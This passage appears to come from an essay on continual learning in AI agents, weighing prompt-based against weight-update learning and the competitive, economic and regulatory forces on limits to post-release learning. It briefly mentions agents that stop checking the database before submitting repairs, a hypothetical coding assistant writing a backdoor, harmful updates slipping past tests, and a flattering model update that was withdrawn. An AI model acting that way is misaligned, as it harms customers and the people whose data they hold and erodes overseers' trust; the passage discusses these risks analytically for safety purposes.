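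The prompt alone achieved about 90% of the gain from using the prompt and weight updates together. Adding weight updates lowered success in the app environment, and the average improvement from adding them, 2.2 points, is small compared with the variation between runs. But the task sequences were short (21 to 44 tasks), and the longest was the only one where weight updates alone did as well as the prompt. Weight updates might therefore become more valuable as experience accumulates, since a prompt has limited space.

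Weight updates also corrected a bad habit. Agents that relied on the prompt increasingly submitted database repairs without running a query first. They seemed to treat checking the current answer like looking up facts they already knew. Reinforcement learning restored the checks, and the agents still saved time by reusing what they knew about the other environments. A limit tight enough to prevent that learning could have left the agents less careful.

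### Open-ended learning and ordinary jobs

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, who makes the strongest claim for weight updates. Byrnes doubts that language models are capable of open-ended learning, which means inventing new fields, then further fields that build on those, without human help, much as humanity has done over the past 30,000 years. But Byrnes argues that if they are capable of it, it must involve changing their weights, because models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas that were absent from their training. Relying on the context window would mean putting centuries of such ideas into the prompt and expecting the model to work with them fluently.

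In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche makes a more cautious version of the argument. Learning from a prompt probably recombines concepts a model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones. The evidence is still limited, and the largest of the new designs Knoche discusses had 8 billion parameters.

Most jobs don't require founding a new science. The essay that quotes Byrnes finds it plausible that bounded, human-readable updates will be enough to automate most white-collar work, and cites HunterJay's post *Prosaic Continual Learning* for the full argument. It suggests that some of the hardest problems, such as cancer research, may still need unbounded weight updates. Knoche also takes seriously the case for external memory, which is that coding agents already work well with instruction files, retrieval and summaries, and that engineers built aeroplanes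 without copying the flapping wings of birds.

The results of Mirtaheri and colleagues support this view for repeated work in a single environment, while the share-price experiment is evidence against it when the lesson is hard to put into words. CodeBot could learn a company's coding rules from notes, but it might need weight updates to develop an experienced engineer's sense of which designs will cause trouble later.

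### Competitive pressure

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is common, open-source developers will release agents with unbounded updates. If those agents are much more capable than bounded ones, companies that would otherwise have kept their limits will have a reason to loosen them. Knoche suggests the demand might come from companies that pay for a model and continually retrain it on their own code, documents and staff messages, until it knows more about the organisation than any employee. Since companies already pay more than $200,000 for one senior engineer, such a service could be worth its cost.

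The loosening that developers have documented happened in training before release, where they wanted to improve scores, reduce computation or work within limited memory. Looser settings can spread quickly. DAPO's developers published their method and code in March 2025, and Mistral was building on their changes by June. A race to loosen limits on learning after release is still a prediction.

The prediction also requires a large gap in capability, which open models may not achieve. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* described closed models as pulling further ahead on complex tasks, so an open agent would have to gain enough from unbounded learning to make up for a weaker starting point. Competition between closed models could create the same pressure without open models, since Cursor already promotes its product by citing measured gains from frequent updates.

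### Forces on the other side

Failed updates can cost a developer as much as all its updates earn. Suppose each of CodeBot's 1,752 updates a year earns its developer $1,000, and each harmful update that gets past the tests costs $2 million. At the error rates in the earlier example, about 0.88 harmful updates get through each year, so the expected losses of $1.75 million cancel the gain. Even under strong competition, a developer will sometimes give up a new version. OpenAI has withdrawn a flattering GPT-4o update and the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though both cases involved ordinary training rather than continuous learning.

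This calculation restrains a developer only if the developer pays for the harm. When CodeBot writes a backdoor, the first victims are its customers and the people whose data those customers hold. Liability could make the developer pay, which would give it a reason to keep records showing that every released version stayed within its tested limits. The law on harm from a model that changed after its sale is still largely untested, so the effect of liability is also mostly a prediction.

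Many customers want stable behaviour. A business that builds software on a model, for example, has to retest that software whenever the model changes. Developers can satisfy such customers by letting them stay on one version, without slowing the learning for everyone else. Customer demand can also lead developers to loosen the limits. CodeBot's users complain about refusals, and a rival that refuses less could attract them.

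The cost of running many different models may hold back some kinds of learning. Knoche notes that servers work efficiently because they process many users' requests together with the same weights, which they can't do if each user has different weights. Knoche therefore expects the first products to calculate updates separately and share them among many users. Small adapters reduce the problem, and it hardly affects a single shared model like CodeBot, so there would still be pressure to loosen CodeBot's limits.

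Regulation is strongest where a product needs approval before sale. A maker of medical devices can't loosen its limits beyond what the regulator has authorised, whatever its rivals do. The EU's rule for high-risk systems that keep learning should have a similar effect once it applies. But neither set of rules normally covers general coding assistants, which are among the first products to learn from their users every few hours.
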